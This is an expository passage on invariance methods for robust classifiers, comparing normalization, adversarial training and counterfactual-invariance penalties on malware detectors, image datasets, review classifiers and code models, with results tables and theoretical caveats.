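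| Classifier | Clean | Attacked with the 35 normalized rewrites | Same, attacker takes the normalizer into account | Attacked with all 42 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no defence | 88.4% | 21.1% | 21.1% | 0.9% |
| LSTM, adversarial training | 76.7% | 30.8% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| LSTM, normalized | 78.7% | 73.7% | 71.2% | 49.9% |
| Random forest, no defence | 90.4% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 1.0% |
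| Random forest, normalized | 76.1% | 72.3% | 70.5% | 37.3% |

If the normalizer were exact, the normalized LSTM would have the same accuracy in the first three columns. The fall from 78.7% to 73.7% and 71.2% shows how often equivalent files ended up in different forms. The larger fall to 49.9% comes from the seven rewrites that the normalizer doesn't cover, including renaming.

Normalization lowered the LSTM's clean accuracy by 9.7 points. By the break-even calculation used for the ransomware, the benefit of normalization outweighs this loss if attackers have altered more than about 16% of the files, whichever of the three attacks they use.

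Adversarial training did much worse, but only a weakened form of it was practical. Wang and colleagues had to cut back the search for attacked files during training, and training still took more than 20 days. Ordinary training took less than 12 hours, and normalization added less than 12 more. The adversarially trained LSTM was about 60% accurate against the weak attack it had trained on, but only 30.8% accurate against the full attack. A developer with far more computing power might get better results.

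In the malware experiment, the attacker could swap interchangeable functions and add superfluous calls:

| Detector | Malware missed, clean | Malware missed, attacked | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.2% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial training on added calls only | 6.4% | 89.9% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training on both changes | 5.8% | 27.9% | 12.1% |
| Combined method | 5.0% | 5.5% | 11.9% |

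Most of the 27.9% came from an attack too slow to use during training. Normalization guarantees protection against swapped functions without a search for the worst combination. The protection against added calls isn't guaranteed, so the 5.5% covers only the three attack methods that Wang and colleagues tried.

On a test set that was half malware, clean accuracy was 91.9% without a defence and about 91.6% with the combined method. This difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The copy of a function that a program calls apparently gave this detector little information beyond what it could learn from other features.

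In the 2020 version of the work, Wang and colleagues applied the combined method to hue shifts in CIFAR-10 photographs. They shifted the hue of each image until the top left pixel had a hue of 1, which makes all hue-shifted copies of a photograph identical. They then used adversarial training against small pixel changes. The attacker changed pixels by up to 4/255 and then tried 20 evenly spaced hue shifts.

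| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, pixel changes only | 78.6% | 28.5% |
| Adversarial, pixel changes and hue shifts | 73.7% | 50.0% |
| Hue normalized, then adversarial for pixel changes | 73.4% | 54.9% |

Both ways of handling hue lower clean accuracy by about 5 points. This may be because hue helps to identify the objects (many airplanes, for example, appear against a blue sky), though the training could also be at fault. The normalizer is also sensitive to the corner pixel when that pixel is nearly grey, because a tiny change can then alter its hue a lot, and with it the hue of the whole normalized image. An attack aimed at that pixel might lower the 54.9%.

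### Penalizing changed answers

Developers can also leave the inputs alone and add a penalty to the training objective. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, minimize the average of

loss(f(x), y) + λ · max over x′ in T(x) of D(f(x′), f(x))

where D measures how far apart two predictions are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty compares the classifier's answers with each other, not with the label. They also tried versions in which the loss itself uses the altered image.

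They tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified all 775 versions correctly. Besides CIFAR-10, they used SVHN, a dataset of digits from photographs of house numbers.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, worst version | SVHN, clean | SVHN, worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.11% | 9.52% | 95.48% | 18.85% |
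| Random rotations and shifts | 89.93% | 58.29% | 93.97% | 82.60% |
| Adversarial | 91.76% | 71.17% | 96.03% | 90.35% |
| Adversarial with penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% | 96.13% | 92.71% |

On SVHN, the penalty raised worst-case accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues prove that the most robust classifier also has the lowest ordinary loss if every version of an image has the same label probabilities. This is the independence condition from the ransomware example, with the angle in place of the secret pattern. House numbers meet it well, because they are photographed at many angles and a small tilt doesn't change the digit. However, the theorem assumes that images fall into separate sets of versions, but the ranges of 30 degrees around two versions of an image can overlap. The worst-case figures may also be slightly too high, because Yang and colleagues chose λ using the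 test images.

A penalty makes changed answers less common but can't rule them out, which is Wang and colleagues' main objection to it. Some methods guarantee that the answer stays the same under a limited number of changes to the input. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) describes one that calculates a number r for each program, where modifying up to r identifiers, such as variable names, can't change the model's prediction.

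### Why the right penalty depends on cause and effect

Normalization and the penalties above require someone to produce altered inputs, which is difficult for properties such as the sentiment of a text. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, look for a substitute that needs only ordinary data. Let Z be the property that should not matter, and X(z) the input that we would have seen if Z had been z and nothing else had been different. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

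f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Invariance can't be checked directly, because nobody observes both X(z) and X(z′). But an invariant classifier's predictions must satisfy a form of statistical independence from Z, which a penalty can enforce if the data record Z. The marginal version of the penalty compares the predictions for all inputs with Z = 0 to those for all inputs with Z = 1, and the conditional version makes the same comparison separately for each label.

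The ransomware example, in which the label causes the pattern, shows why the choice between the marginal and conditional penalties matters. A perfect detector that runs each program and ignores the pattern would classify 97.5% of the programs without the pattern as ransomware, but only 4.3% of those with it, because those are the true proportions. The marginal penalty would be large for this detector, even though it is the one we want. The conditional penalty would be zero, because the detector classifies all ransomware and all zip tools correctly, with or without the pattern.

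The marginal penalty can be right when the input causes the label. Veitch and colleagues use the example of predicting how many readers will vote a product review helpful. The text influences the votes, and the prediction should not depend on whether the review is positive. Books might get more positive reviews than other products, and their buyers might also vote more generously. An invariant classifier might use only the text's level of detail. If detail is unrelated to sentiment, the classifier's predictions are independent of sentiment over all reviews, so the marginal penalty is zero.

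Among reviews with many votes, however, sentiment and detail are not independent. A negative review in that group is less likely to be about a book, so it probably got its votes by being detailed, while a positive one may have got them because book readers vote generously. The conditional penalty would therefore push the classifier away from the right answer. If sentiment and votes were instead associated because of how someone selected the reviews, the conditional penalty could be the right one.

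Veitch and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews. In one experiment, they marked the words "the" and "a" so that the marks were associated with the review's score. When they switched the marks, the model trained with the conditional penalty changed its predicted label for 1.4% of reviews. The best model trained with the marginal penalty changed its label for 2.8%, and its ordinary accuracy was much lower. In another experiment, the model had to recognise reviews of clothing and ignore sentiment. The product influences the text, so the conditional penalty was the right choice, and the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives.

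The right penalty also helped when the association between sentiment and label changed. Models trained without a penalty lost accuracy rapidly, and in the helpfulness task they fell below chance when the association was reversed. Models with the right penalty lost less accuracy, but they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data because they no longer used the association.

Independence is much weaker than invariance. Suppose Z is 0 or 1, and a system tosses a fair coin once for each input and reports whether the coin matches Z. It reports a match half the time for either value of Z, so its reports are independent of Z. But changing Z for any one input always changes the report. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) use a model of this kind and prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often predictions change when Z changes. Developers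 who use an independence penalty therefore still need to test the model on altered inputs, as Veitch and colleagues did.

Fawkes and Evans also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant classifier can use only variables that Z does not affect. If Z affects everything, the classifier must give every input the same answer. Interchangeable functions are an exception. The choice between two copies of a function affects both functions' entries in the feature vector, but not whether the program calls at least one of them. Such exceptions are rare among arbitrary causal models, but programmers create them deliberately when they write several functions to do the same job.

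*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies an independence penalty to reward models so that their scores do not depend on properties such as answer length. It acknowledges that independence is necessary but not sufficient.

### When invariance raises clean accuracy

Ignoring non-semantic features can even improve accuracy on unaltered inputs. In *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) took four existing models that turn a program into a list of numbers and trained them further on Java and Python functions, each paired with rewritten versions of itself. The rewrites renamed variables, exchanged "for" and "while" loops, reversed "if" statements and changed how the code increments a variable. The training objective combined filling in hidden words with a contrastive loss, which moved the representations of versions of the same function closer together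 and those of different functions further apart.

In one test, the models had to find programs that solve the same problem as a given program. The figures below show how well GraphCodeBERT, one of the four models, ranked the right programs above the others, where 100 is perfect. The rewritten programs combine all the applicable rewrites.

| Dataset | Original programs, before → after | Rewritten programs, before → after |
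|---|---|---|
| Java250 | 82.2 → 84.4 | 53.5 → 62.3 |
| Python800 | 86.1 → 86.7 | 65.9 → 73.9 |
| C++1400 | 58.8 → 59.2 | 30.3 → 33.7 |
| POJ104 (C and C++) | 84.1 → 90.7 | 58.6 → 67.3 |

He and colleagues also had the models name the problem that each program solves. Across both tasks, scores on rewritten programs rose in all 32 comparisons, while scores on original programs rose in 30 and fell by 0.3 points or less in the other two.

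The extra training recovered a median of 29.6% of the performance lost to rewriting in the search task and 8.7% in the naming task, so the models are still not invariant. The test used the same kinds of rewrites as the training. The smallest differences may be due to chance, because He and colleagues trained each model only once.

Training on rewritten code raised the score of another of the models, CodeBERT, on the original POJ104 programs only when He and colleagues included the contrastive loss. The score rose from 85.5 to 88.8 with that loss and fell to 83.9 without it.

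Loops and variable names helped to identify a program's author, but which problem a program solves depends on what it does. A model that predicts the problem loses little or nothing by ignoring the choice of loop, and what it learns from one version of a program applies to other versions. Invariance is therefore most likely to raise clean accuracy when the meaning nearly determines the label, training examples are limited, and the clean data contain many versions of the same thing.

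Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, show how to check part of this in advance for transformations such as rotation. They train a classifier to tell original inputs from randomly transformed ones. If all versions of an input are equally common, the classifier's accuracy can be no better than 50%. If every original image is upright and the transformations are quarter turns, it can reach 87.5%, since a quarter of the random turns leave the image upright. They then try to predict the label from the orientation alone, and compare the result with the same prediction after randomizing the orientation. If the original orientation predicts the label better, invariance will probably discard useful information, as it does for a 6 and a 9.

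Even that check can miss a loss. Lawrence and colleagues prove that, for a type of linear regression, invariance can increase the error even if the true answer doesn't depend on the transformation. This can happen when the model has more adjustable parameters than training examples and a feature that the transformation changes is strongly correlated with one that matters. The changeable feature then helps the model estimate the answer from limited data.

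### When to keep a predictive feature

Ignoring a feature protects against people who can change it and would gain from doing so. If there are no such people, ignoring it may only lower accuracy. For example, a machine that reads postcodes from upright envelopes should use orientation to distinguish a 6 from a 9, unless someone has a reason to feed the envelopes in upside down.

Sometimes people can remove a feature but not add it. Suppose the zip tools' developers replace their secret pattern with a digital signature, a code that doesn't affect what a program does and that only someone with their secret key can produce. If 180 of the 200 zip tools have the signature and none of the 800 pieces of ransomware do, a detector that uses it is 98% accurate, compared with 80% for one that ignores it. Under the strict definition, both have a robust accuracy of 80%, because anyone could delete the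 signature from a zip tool and get it blocked. But neither the developers nor ransomware authors would gain anything by doing that, so ignoring the signature would lower accuracy by 18 points and provide no protection unless someone steals the key.

A feature is also worth keeping if its connection with the label is stable. Veitch and colleagues point out that enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which really are more helpful. Enthusiasm would then affect helpfulness votes through detail, for books and shoes alike. A counterfactually invariant classifier must ignore any detail that comes from enthusiasm, even if it helps predict votes for every kind of product. High accuracy on one dataset does not show that a connection is stable, since the haiku in email headers also worked well for over a year.

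A detector can resist other one-way changes, such as adding superfluous calls to malware, without giving both versions the same label. Wang and colleagues mention earlier detectors whose maliciousness score can only rise when a program gains features. If such a detector flags a piece of malware, the attacker can't evade it by adding calls. Adding calls to a harmless program might get it flagged, but its author has no reason to add them. This design protects only against additions, so an attacker who can replace one function with another may still evade detection.
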